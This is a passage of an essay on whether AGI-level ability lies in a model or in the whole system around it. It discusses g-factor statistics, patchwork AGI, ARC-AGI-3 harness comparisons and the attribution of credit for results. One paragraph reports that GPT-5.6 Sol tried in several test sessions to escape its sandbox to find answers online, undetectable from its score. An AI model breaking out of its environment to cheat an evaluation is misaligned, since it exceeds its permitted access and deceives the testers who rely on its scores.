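Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how their systems work, the parts may not be cleanly separable, and a score for the model alone would not predict how the product behaves. They acknowledge that a model's apparent intelligence will then depend on the harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent on picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A question about a historical event tests memory if the system has no internet access, but it tests searching if the system can search the web.

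### Why correlated scores don't reveal a common cause

Some researchers look for general intelligence in the statistics of test scores. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists call the *positive manifold*. Charles Spearman explained it in 1904 by proposing a single general ability, g. In the common-factor model, which *AI Cartography* (2026) applies to AI benchmarks, the score y of person or model i on test j is

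yᵢⱼ = λⱼgᵢ + εᵢⱼ

where gᵢ is the general ability of i, the loading λⱼ (lambda) is how strongly test j depends on it, and εᵢⱼ (epsilon) is everything else, including luck. If we put all scores on a standard scale and the ε terms are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 would have a correlation of 0.56.

The model fits human data well, but it is not the only one that does. In 2006 van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, asked readers to imagine a survey of lakes in which the lakes with cleaner water also have more fish and more varied plants. Nobody would conclude that lakes have a hidden general quality that causes all of this. Clean water helps plants, plants help fish, and so on. Van der Maas and colleagues suggested that mental abilities develop in the same way, an idea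 they call *mutualism*. A better short-term memory helps a child to find better strategies, for instance, and better strategies make memory more efficient. Their equation for the growth of ability i is

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where xᵢ is the level of the ability, aᵢ its speed of growth, Kᵢ the limit it would reach by itself, and Mᵢⱼ the help it gets from ability j, summed over all the other abilities. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when

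xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

In a model where abilities help each other, each ability ends up at its own limit plus whatever the others contribute. If two abilities help each other with strength c, and their limits are uncorrelated and vary equally from person to person, the correlation between the abilities is 2c/(1 + c²), or about 0.55 when c = 0.3. A common-factor model with two loadings of 0.74 gives the same correlation, but it includes a general cause, which the first model lacks.

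The same is true with more than two abilities. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) point out that mutualism with equal interactions and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same pattern of covariances. They contrast two ways of reading g: it could be like the temperature, which makes a set of thermometers agree by causing all their readings, or like an economic index, which summarises many figures but doesn't cause any of them. We can't tell from correlations alone which it is more like.

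Testing the same people more than once can better distinguish mutualism from the g-factor theory. Kievit and colleagues (2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies made greater gains in reasoning, and those who reasoned better made greater gains in vocabulary, as mutualism predicts and the g-factor theory doesn't. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged six to eight. These results concern only two abilities and don't rule out a general cause alongside mutualism.

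### The general factor across AI models

AI models show the positive manifold more strongly than people do. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40–50% in typical human samples. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the average loading in Ilić and Gignac's study as 0.81, which is consistent with the 66% figure because the share of variation a factor accounts for is the square of the loading (0.81² ≈ 0.66). Later studies report larger shares, with 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and 79% among recent frontier models in *One Capability or Many?* (2026).

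A general factor describes how models differ from one another and doesn't measure how able any of them is, so these figures don't show that modern AI is generally intelligent. Very weak models would also produce a strong general factor if the slightly less weak ones were better at everything. Researchers have found evidence of a general factor in mice. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence because the benchmarks covered a narrower range than human intelligence tests, and because they thought true AGI should also show up in tests of spatial ability.

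Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, do connect AGI with this factor, saying that AGI reflects the shared variance in the performance of artificial systems. Taken literally, this makes AGI a feature of a population. If only one AI system existed, there would be no variation between systems for AGI to reflect, however capable that system was. Their distinction between "intelligence", which is success at novel tasks, and "achievement", which is success after practice on similar tasks, is more useful here. In 2024 they thought the evidence for AI pointed mainly to achievement. A strong general factor is compatible with either, since a developer who trains a model on more practice material of every kind will raise all its scores together.

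In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models tested on five benchmarks. But newer models are better at nearly everything, so release dates alone will produce correlations. Removing the time trend lowered the share to 77%, which is still high. Scores may also be correlated because models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and developers work to improve results on the same well-known benchmarks. On four benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024 but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on. Krakauer connects the decline with specialised reasoning models and with models handing reasoning over to tools. However, the 64% figure comes from just four models, and Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a change.

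A developer could investigate the cause of these correlations more directly by training identical copies of a model on different extra material. If extra programming practice improved legal reasoning, and extra legal practice improved programming, this would suggest mutualism. If each kind of practice improved only its own subject, while a larger network did better at everything, a common cause would be more plausible.

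Even that experiment would not show whether the intelligence is in the model or in the whole system. If testers score each company's model in that company's own harness, a company with an excellent harness will get higher scores on every benchmark, and the statistics will look the same as for a model with a high g. The common-factor equation can't be used to tell these cases apart, because i can stand for a model, an agent or a company's entire product.

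Anyone who wants to claim generality can do without a hidden factor altogether. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, separate *realism*, the view that success on many tasks comes from an underlying trait called intelligence, from *generality*, which is simply good performance across a wide range of tasks. They define the generality of a model M as its expected performance over a distribution Q of tasks t:

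E(M) = 𝔼ₜ∼Q[f_M(t)]

where f_M(t) is its score on task t, from 0 to 1, and 𝔼 means the average over tasks drawn from Q. The definition works equally well if M stands for a complete AI system. It makes generality measurable once somebody has specified Q, but as an average it can conceal a complete failure on a rare and important kind of task, much as Hendrycks and colleagues' total can.

### Intelligence in the whole

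Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, makes the most abstract case for the system-level account. Let f₁ be a piece of AI software, f₂ the hardware that turns the software into behaviour, and f₃ the environment, including the people who decide whether the behaviour counts as success. The outcome is then

f₃(f₂(f₁))

and changing f₂ or f₃ can change it while f₁ stays the same. Bennett concludes that it is pointless to make claims about the outcome from the software alone, and calls the habit of doing so "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body. In the tennis-court example, a model may correctly decide to click on a point 300 pixels from the left of the screen. If the harness has shrunk the screenshot without telling the model, the click will land on the wrong day.

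Bennett applies the same criticism to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. Their measure gives more weight to simpler environments, meaning those that a shorter program can describe. But the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, and any software agent can be rated optimal if the machine is chosen to suit it.

The argument shows that a claim about software is incomplete until the speaker says what will interpret the software and where it will act. We can still make useful claims about software by holding the hardware (f₂) and environment (f₃) fixed and comparing one piece of software with another, or by varying them and testing how widely one piece succeeds. The wider the range of hardware and environments in which it succeeds, the more reason we have to credit the software.

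Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest that general ability might first appear in a network of agents that have complementary skills but are not individually AGIs. They call this "patchwork AGI". In their example, Agent A takes on a financial report and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue, income and other figures from the filings, Agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and Agent A writes the summary. No agent could produce the report alone. Tomašev and colleagues expect economic incentives to favour such networks, since a business will rarely pay for the best model when a cheap specialist is good enough.

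K. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that superintelligent capabilities were more likely to come from many coordinated AI services, each limited to its own task, than from a single agent. In his view, the world might have very powerful AI without any single machine being the AGI. Tomašev and colleagues similarly describe AGI as a "state of affairs", and worry that nobody may notice when it arrives. They suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems that no member could solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general.

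Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, define the system even more broadly. They use Stafford Beer's Viable System Model, which holds that every organisation needs five functions to survive in a changing environment. In a delivery company, drivers carry the parcels (system one), a timetable stops their vans from blocking one another (system two), managers allocate vans and money (system three), planners look out for new roads and competitors (system four), and a board decides what the company is for (system five). Each function may contain a smaller viable system. Fletcher and Vu Khan apply this nesting to models inside agents, agents inside platforms, and platforms inside institutions, and conclude that general intelligence looks more like an emergent property of the whole arrangement than a property of any one product.

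In their view, today's models are strong in system one and weak in the rest. They attribute sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to a weak system five, and vulnerability to malicious instructions hidden in documents to weak coordination and internal control. These diagnoses are suggestive, but almost any fault could be assigned to one of five such broad functions after it has occurred. A better test would be to predict which faults will become rarer, then strengthen one function without changing the model.

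Viability is also different from intelligence, since an organization can survive for a century without solving a new problem, or run out of money despite doing brilliant research. Fletcher and Vu Khan's criteria include economic sustainability and public legitimacy, so a system could suddenly stop counting as generally intelligent because of a new law or a rise in electricity prices. They prefer the term "Artificial Multiple Intelligences", and their criteria make more sense as a standard for systems that institutions can rely on than as a definition of AGI.

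In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room and following an English rulebook to write convincing replies to notes in Chinese, a language he didn't know. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. According to the *systems reply*, the person in the room is only one part, and the understanding belongs to the whole made up of the person, the rulebook and the stored notes. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook and leave the room, and that he would then contain the whole system but still understand no Chinese.

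This dispute is about understanding, which outward behaviour may not reveal. Most definitions of AGI are based on performance, and for those the systems reply is stronger, because the person with the rulebook can answer the notes and the person without it can't. Searle's answer has a close counterpart in engineering, where developers can train a model to do unprompted what once required instructions from its harness. The ability then moves from Σ into θ, although the system as a whole may perform no better than before.

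### How far the system extends

*Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) proposes a way to recognise when a whole has an ability that its parts lack. Its example is a battery, a wire and a socket, which together will light any working bulb screwed into the socket. No single part or pair of parts can do this, so the ability belongs to all three together. The test requires that the whole has the ability and that no smaller subsystem has it. The ability must also show itself under suitable conditions when the system is left alone, though interference such as a short circuit can suppress it.

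The financial agents could meet these conditions for producing financial reports, but that is a single ability. A collection of narrow agents would be general only if their combined skills covered a very wide range and something directed each new task to the right agents. If Agent A can do this for every task, including those that nobody foresaw, then A already has much of the general ability and is a good candidate for the component-level account. Tomašev and colleagues also allow for a system with no central coordinator, where agents find one another through a market or a directory. Testers could distinguish these cases by replacing A with a simple fixed rule for assigning work. If the group could still handle as wide a range of tasks, its generality did not come from the coordinator.

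Dividing the work also adds opportunities for error. The financial report has five steps, counting A's planning and its summary separately. If each step goes right 95% of the time and one mistake spoils the report, the group will succeed only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Agents can improve this rate by checking one another's work, but the added risk of error is a reason to test the group itself rather than infer its ability from the members' scores.

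A common objection to the system-level account is that it makes AGI trivial, because any large company, or humanity with an internet connection, can already do most of what people can do. Barack and Jaegle's conditions rule out the company because each employee is a smaller subsystem that already has general intelligence. The company may be more productive than its employees, but general intelligence did not first appear at the company level. The internet fails for a different reason, which is that nobody can hand it a task and wait for the result. Somebody has to search, choose, combine and check, and that person supplies much of the intelligence.

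Mixed groups of people and machines are harder to classify. Tomašev and colleagues admit that human participation arguably trivialises their idea, but would still recognise a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if the machines set the objectives, coordinated the work, and gave people only narrow or physical jobs. But a narrow job can be decisive. If a system consults a chemist for two minutes in a month-long project, the chemist may supply the project's only original idea. Anyone making a claim about such a system needs to specify the people's role in advance and record what they contributed.

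Fletcher and Vu Khan include human oversight and organisations as parts of the whole system. A university with no AI would meet much of their description, so we learn little about the machines in a system from a claim that the whole is generally intelligent. If a defender can add another database, agent or expert after each failure, the claim also becomes an unlimited "some" claim again, so the parties must fix the system's boundary before the test begins.

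The opposite objection to the component-level account is that it sets a standard for machines that nobody applies to people. Accountants use spreadsheets and doctors consult records, and we don't say that this masks a deficiency. Psychologists usually take tools away during a test to isolate one ability, but they don't conclude that a person who needs a diary can't manage their life. Burnell and colleagues propose giving human participants the same tools as the system. This makes the comparison fairer, but finding out how the system would do without the tools requires a second test.

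Barack and Jaegle themselves draw the more radical conclusion that intelligence belongs to the "agent-in-context". They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that an agent's performance will generally not carry over to a new context, where context includes the environment, other agents, language and technology. They infer that intelligence is tied to particular tasks and that we can't measure different agents on a single scale.

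Defenders of system-level AGI should hesitate to use this argument as support. If different agents' intelligence is incommensurable, no system of any size can match human intelligence in general. An ability also doesn't necessarily belong to everything it depends on. Swimmers can't swim without water, but we credit the ability to the swimmer, not the pool. Barack and Jaegle do establish that a claim of ability should say in which contexts it holds. We can then measure how much of its performance an agent keeps when the context changes. An agent that adapts to almost any office has something closer to general intelligence than the narrow ability of an agent that can work in only one office with one set of tools.

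### What each account predicts

The two accounts lead to different predictions about what happens when engineers alter a system. In the table below, *breadth* means the share of a fixed list of task types on which the system matches people.

| Change | Component-level account expects | System-level account expects |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the harness, keep the model | Most of the breadth survives in any competent harness | Much of the breadth may disappear, even in a harness that works well for other models |
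| Swap the model, keep the harness | Breadth rises or falls with the new model's own abilities | A weaker model may do just as well if it can fill the same role |
| Remove one part | Only the tasks that need that part suffer | Failures spread to tasks with no obvious connection to the part |
| Move several models to another system | The best model remains the best | The ranking may change |

Any system will fail without its model, but it will also fail without its power supply, so failure after removing a part doesn't show that general intelligence lies in that part. A more informative test is whether a smaller system keeps the breadth after the removal. If Astra in a very simple harness could still do nearly everything on the list, the rest of the harness was useful but the generality did not depend on it.

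Swapping parts gives the clearest comparison if testers try every combination. With two models, θ₁ and θ₂, and two harnesses, Σ₁ and Σ₂, write B for breadth in percentage points and calculate

I = B(θ₁, Σ₁) − B(θ₁, Σ₂) − B(θ₂, Σ₁) + B(θ₂, Σ₂)

Suppose that θ₁ scores 80 in one harness and 75 in the other, while θ₂ scores 40 and 35. Then I = 0, and θ₁ is far better in both harnesses, which fits the component-level account. If θ₁ instead scores 80 and 40, while θ₂ scores 35 and 75, then I = 80. Neither model is better in general, because each does well only in the right harness, which fits the system-level account. Even when I = 0, the harness may deserve credit as a component too, because it could add the same large amount to every model's score.

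The few results mentioned so far point in both directions. Guides that helped OpenAI's earlier models make Astra worse, so the effect of the harness depends on the model. Nvidia's additions to Claude Opus 5 show that a harness can make a very large difference on one benchmark, but a defender of the component-level account can reply that the additions merely let the model use an ability it already had, as glasses let a person read. Answering that objection would require experiments that vary one part at a time, including a test of a much weaker model with the same additions.

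Both claims can be stated precisely enough to be proved false. Someone who attributes general intelligence to the model might claim that Astra will keep at least 90% of its breadth in each of five harnesses chosen by other people. Someone who attributes it to the whole system might claim that no smaller subsystem will keep more than half of the system's breadth. Testing every smaller subsystem is rarely practical, because a system with n removable parts has 2ⁿ − 2 of them, excluding the empty one. That makes six for the battery, wire and socket, but 1,022 for a system with ten parts. Testers can start with the most likely counterexample, which is usually the strongest model with the minimum software it needs to act. If that keeps more than half of the breadth, the system-level claim is false and testers can skip the rest.

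## Separating what the model, its software and its human helpers contribute

In 2026, ARC Prize, several AI companies and some independent developers ran the same few models on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles in many harnesses. Nobody planned these runs as a single experiment, and most pairs of runs differ in more than one way. They are still the best evidence available on how much of a system's success comes from the model and how much from the software around it.

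### How the games work

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 hand-made games, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. The player gets no instructions and has to work out by trial and error what the shapes are, what the actions do and how to win. In one game, action 3 turns a container, action 5 dips it in paint, and the aim is to reproduce a pattern in the top-left corner. Claude Opus 4.7 had seen the effect of both actions by its sixth move, but it never combined them and scored zero.

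The score, called relative human action efficiency, depends on how many moves the player needs. About 500 members of the public played the games for ARC Prize, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. Under the rule that ARC Prize published at launch, an agent that finishes a level in a actions, when the baseline is h, earns

s = min(1, h/a)²

If the baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, it earns a quarter of the credit. An agent that never finishes earns nothing. A total of 100% means the agent finished every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline. People can solve all the games, yet OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. A machine with a middling score may therefore be finishing the games, but using more actions than the baseline.

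Only moves made in the game affect the score. An agent loses no points for thinking for an hour between moves, or for writing its own copy of the game and trying ten thousand plans in it. This scoring favours any harness that lets a model use more computation to make fewer moves.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* has results from two harnesses. The *Standard harness* is the same for every company, and the model carries forward only the visible notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter* uses memory features that the model's developer built. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compacts a long history into a shorter version, so the model can keep using earlier work.

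Anyone can play the 25 public games, but ARC Prize also keeps a *semi-private* set unpublished and uses it for the scores it verifies.

### One model in four harnesses

Changing the software had already raised scores in the previous year's contest. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes *refinement loops*, in which a program repeatedly revises its answer in response to feedback, as the main development of that contest. The effect was much larger in the interactive games.

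In July, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to two features of the official harness. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI gives scores only with both settings off or both on, so they don't show how much each contributed.

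Other developers got better results from Sol. Jeremy Berman gave it a coding agent, a command for making moves and a log of the game so far, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026). *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, introduced Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened, and use it to plan moves.

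| Harness | What Sol has between moves | Score on public games |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Visible notes and recent history | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's | Its own past reasoning; compacted history | 38.3% |
| Berman's, with Codex | A computer for writing and running code; a log | 73.7% |
| Schema | A routine for building and testing a model of the game | 95.35% |

Sol's weights were the same in all four, but the effort settings varied, and Schema also allowed second attempts. When Sol scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues reran the game at a higher setting and kept the better result. A system that wins a certain game 80% of the time will win 1 − 0.2² = 96% of the time if it gets a second try after each failure, even though it is no better at the game. In Berman's tests, Claude Opus 5 scored 96.2% with one attempt at each game and 99.3% with two. Schema's best result, 98.98%, used Claude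 Opus 4.8 for the first attempts and Claude Fable 5 for the reruns, so it is the score of a system with two models and a rule for choosing between their results.

Berman's logs also show that in 7 of 25 sessions, Sol tried to break out of its sealed environment to look for answers online, while Opus 5 never did. An agent that succeeded would have used other people's solutions, and testers could not have detected this from the score alone.

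Nvidia scored 100% on the public games, completing all 183 levels. Its harness has a supervisor that checks whether the main agent seems to be repeating itself without making progress and can suggest a different strategy. TechRepublic compared this result with the roughly 30% that Opus 5 scores by itself, but the two scores are not directly comparable. The 30.16% in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) is a verified score, apparently from the semi-private games, whereas ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* accepts ARC-AGI-3 results on the public games only. Sol scored higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones even in the official harness. Developers can also study the public games while designing a harness.

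An early experiment with Duke University, reported by The Decoder, showed how much human help can affect a score. In a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the builders knew and 0% on one they didn't. They had worked out the first game, and their solution didn't help with the second. Human help is much less likely to explain the result from Berman's harness, because it contained no code or carefully designed prompt for ARC puzzles. Opus 5 worked out which tools it needed and wrote 269 programs during the run.

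Karten makes a cleaner comparison in *Continual Harness*, keeping the model and its connection to the games the same while testing two harnesses that both revise an agent's skills as it plays. One scored 20.54% and cost $774, while the other scored 8.25% and cost $5,674. This is good evidence that harness design matters, though both scores are low.

### Dividing the credit for Astra's score

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which it attributed to the model. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributed the score to the harness because Astra had scored 62.7% in the Standard harness. The full results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* support neither description. ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much reasoning the model does before acting.

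| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain from adapter (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two scores in the news come from different effort settings, as Astra scored 62.7% at max effort and 99.9% at high effort. The adapter adds 35.9 points when both harnesses run at max effort and 80.5 points when both run at low effort.

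Moving Astra from low effort in the Standard harness to max effort in the adapter raises its score by 81.1 points, from 17.5% to 98.6%. How much of that gain we credit to effort and how much to the adapter depends on which we change first. If we raise the effort first, effort gets 45.2 points and the adapter 35.9. If we switch the harness first, the adapter gets 80.5 and effort 0.6. Averaging over the two orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value, gives the adapter 58.2 points and effort 22.9. The average is a reasonable convention for dividing credit, but it doesn't describe anything Astra did, because more effort helped a great deal in the Standard harness and hardly at all in the adapter.

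The model's share is even harder to isolate, since the weights are the same in every cell of the table. Removing the model would eliminate every point, and removing the adapter lowers the score by between 36 and 80 points. If we credit each component with the points lost when it is removed, the credits add up to more than the total score, so no single percentage represents the model's share.

In the table, every score with the adapter is within a few points of 100%, so more reasoning effort could hardly improve them. Effort might matter more on harder games. With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Perhaps a model that does no hidden reasoning puts more of its thinking into its notes, which carry over to the next move. The difference could also be luck, which could be checked with repeated runs.

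### Restored memory or added ability?

OpenAI's explanation of Sol's scores may also apply to Astra's, in which case the adapter merely stops the test from erasing the model's memory. The adapter contains no puzzle strategies, and the reasoning it preserves was generated by Astra. On the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, ARC Prize found that the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes). If the harness had been supplying ability through extra computation, we would expect the adapter runs to use more tokens.

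On the other reading, memory is part of the system that earned the score. The Standard harness still gives a model some memory, since Astra can write down anything and read it on the next move. Deciding what to write down is also a skill. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Decoder reports that the foundation originally excluded custom harnesses to measure the AI's general intelligence rather than the ingenuity of the people who build systems around it.

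Both readings are compatible with all the scores, and the better one depends on the comparison. A shared set-up has obvious advantages for ranking companies' models, and The Decoder quotes ARC Prize as saying that it rejected OpenAI's settings in July to keep comparisons fair. For comparing Astra with people, the adapter is closer to the human conditions, because the testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter but could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Constantin's headline goes too far, because the adapter restored something that every human player had. Still, a customer who runs Astra without those memory features will get a much less able system.

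If the harness were mainly responsible for Astra's high score, the same features should raise a weaker model's score nearly as high. Retained reasoning and compaction brought Sol to only 38.3%, on games that seem to be easier than the ones on which Astra scored 98.6%. The two models were 55 points apart on the semi-private games in the Standard harness and about 60 points apart with memory restored, although the second gap compares scores from different sets of games. Astra thus kept its advantage when the harness changed, as the component-level account predicts.

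Results from harnesses that can run code fit that account less well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model that Frieder compressed to fit on a single graphics card. The system played for nine hours without internet access, recording confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition. That is higher than Astra's best score in the Standard harness, though on a different set of games. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices, including further training of the model's weights, so the harness alone does not explain the score.

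### The scores in December

By December, the leading companies' models had nearly reached the top of the scale. The adapter column below comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the Standard scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize doesn't name the harness in its list, but its figures for Astra and Gemini match Faisal's adapter scores, so the figure for Claude is presumably an adapter score too.

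| Model | Standard harness | Company's own adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Claude leads in the Standard harness, but Astra leads with adapters. The system-level account predicts this kind of change in ranking, but the evidence here is weak. Each company has its own adapter, so the adapter scores compare three pairs of model and harness, and they differ by only 2.5 points. The Standard scores differ by more than 30 points, which a buyer could not tell from the adapter scores alone. The perfect score covers only this kind of game, and ARC Prize said before Astra's success that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI.

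### When extra software or extra agents don't help

Elaborate harnesses improved results on ARC-AGI-3, but they do not always help. *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared two commercial coding harnesses with METR's own simpler ones. It measured the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Neither commercial harness gave its model a statistically significant advantage. METR's simple harnesses already let a model run code and see its earlier work. The official ARC harness did not let a model run code and restricted its access to earlier work, so much of the improvement on the puzzles may come from adding these two abilities.

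The first prize round of the ARC-AGI-3 competition supports the same conclusion. Tufa Labs won a prize with a small open model in a deliberately light harness. According to ARC Prize, the team said that hand-crafted tools made its results worse. The team credited its gains to better base models and to letting the model see the games as images.

Adding agents can also make a system perform worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 180 combinations of team, model and task, keeping the tools and computing budget the same. In some teams the agents worked independently, in others they conferred as equals, and in others a coordinator assigned and checked the work. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task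 in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

This is partly because communication uses up the budget. Errors also spread between agents and, by Kim and colleagues' measure, were amplified 17.2 times by independent agents, compared with 4.4 times in teams with a coordinator. Using a team also tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. A claim that "the system" succeeded because of its many agents therefore needs a comparison with one agent that has the whole team's budget.

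### Recording human help

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, announced on 8 September, involved far more agents than any of these experiments. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026) reported that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, that is about 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years for one person. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer has checked it.

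Such a large team can work well in mathematics because a proof checker rejects mistakes before they spread. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent works alone and has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a proof. The chance that at least one of 10,000 agents succeeds is then 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000, or about 86%. The team would probably solve a problem that any given member would almost certainly fail to solve. Agents may also share partial results, which makes it even harder to tell what each one contributed.

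The human contribution is in dispute. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work, and says that the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced the model. The computer check can't resolve this, because it establishes only that the proof is correct.

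A record made at the time would help separate these contributions. It should start with the choice of problem. Mathematicians had already stated the Navier–Stokes problem precisely, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had put a prize on it in 2000, so the agents didn't have to find a worthwhile question, which is a large part of research. The record should also include everything people told the system about how to proceed, including hints in the prompts, and any unpublished work it could access. It should log each time someone restarted, redirected or stopped an agent, and why. Finally, it should identify who or what chose among the outputs. If an automatic checker picks one correct proof out of a thousand attempts, the selection is the system's own work, but a mathematician who reads a thousand sketches and spots the promising one may have done the hardest part.

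A brief intervention can be decisive, so counting interventions is not enough. When a task is practical to repeat, testers can measure a hint's effect by running the system with and without it. If the system succeeds 60% of the time with the hint and 5% without, most of its success depends on the hint. A third group of runs, with an equally long but useless hint, would show whether the content mattered or just the encouragement to keep going. Nobody will repeat 880,000 agent-hours of work to test a hint, but a team could test the same hint on smaller problems of the same kind.

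### Why achievements of different systems don't add up

Faisal reports that ARC Prize, in discussing the year's results, mentioned the Navier–Stokes proof and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. ARC Prize thinks the proofs drew on the same abilities as the games, such as planning and memory. That may be right, and the three successes together are impressive evidence about what AI can do. But they came from three different systems. An unreleased OpenAI model and thousands of agents found the first proof, the mathematician Alpöge found the second working with Claude, and GPT-6.2 Astra, running in an adapter, got the perfect score on the games.

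No single system has done all three, so counting them as the achievements of one general intelligence again confuses "each task has been done by some system" with "some system has done all the tasks". An engineer could connect the three systems and send each problem to the right one, but that would create a fourth system. Testers would have to check that it chooses the right part for each problem, including problems unlike these three. Even Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% belong to different systems, so a claim that combines the independence of the first with the score of the second is true of neither system.

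### A procedure for attributing results

The following procedure would avoid most of these problems.

1. Fix the system. Write down the version of the model, its effort setting, the harness, the tools, the number of agents, the budget and what people may do. Use tasks that the builders have not seen.
2. Run the whole system several times on each task. Decide beforehand whether the first attempt or the best attempt counts.
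3. Change one part, restore it, then change the next. Informative changes include a minimal harness, a weaker model, a single agent with the whole budget, and no human hints.
4. Change parts together where they may interact. Four parts with two versions each give 16 combinations. If that is too many, begin with two models in two harnesses.
5. Report every condition, including the failures and the costs.

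The most useful first step in explaining Nvidia's perfect score would be to run Claude Opus 5 and the much weaker Claude Haiku 5.5 on the semi-private games, each in both the Standard harness and Nvidia's. ARC Prize lists Haiku at 2.82%. If Haiku reached 90% in Nvidia's harness, the harness would account for most of the difference between success and failure on these games. If Haiku stayed below 10% there while Opus scored close to 100%, the harness would be letting Opus use an ability that Haiku lacks.

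## Choosing the tasks, and what existing benchmarks leave out

Knowing exactly how much Claude Opus 5 and the harness each contributed to Nvidia's perfect score would explain the system's performance only on some grid games. Claims about AGI cover most tasks, most valuable work, or everything people can do. Before a score can support a claim that broad, someone has to list the tasks and decide how much each one counts.

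### Why "most tasks" needs weights

Suppose a system beats experienced people on 80% of software tasks and 30% of teaching tasks. If software makes up 70% of the list and teaching 30%, the system wins on 65% of tasks overall (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30). If the proportions are reversed, the same system wins on 45%. It beats people on "most tasks" whenever software makes up more than 40% of the list, so the claim is neither true nor false until the speaker chooses the proportions.

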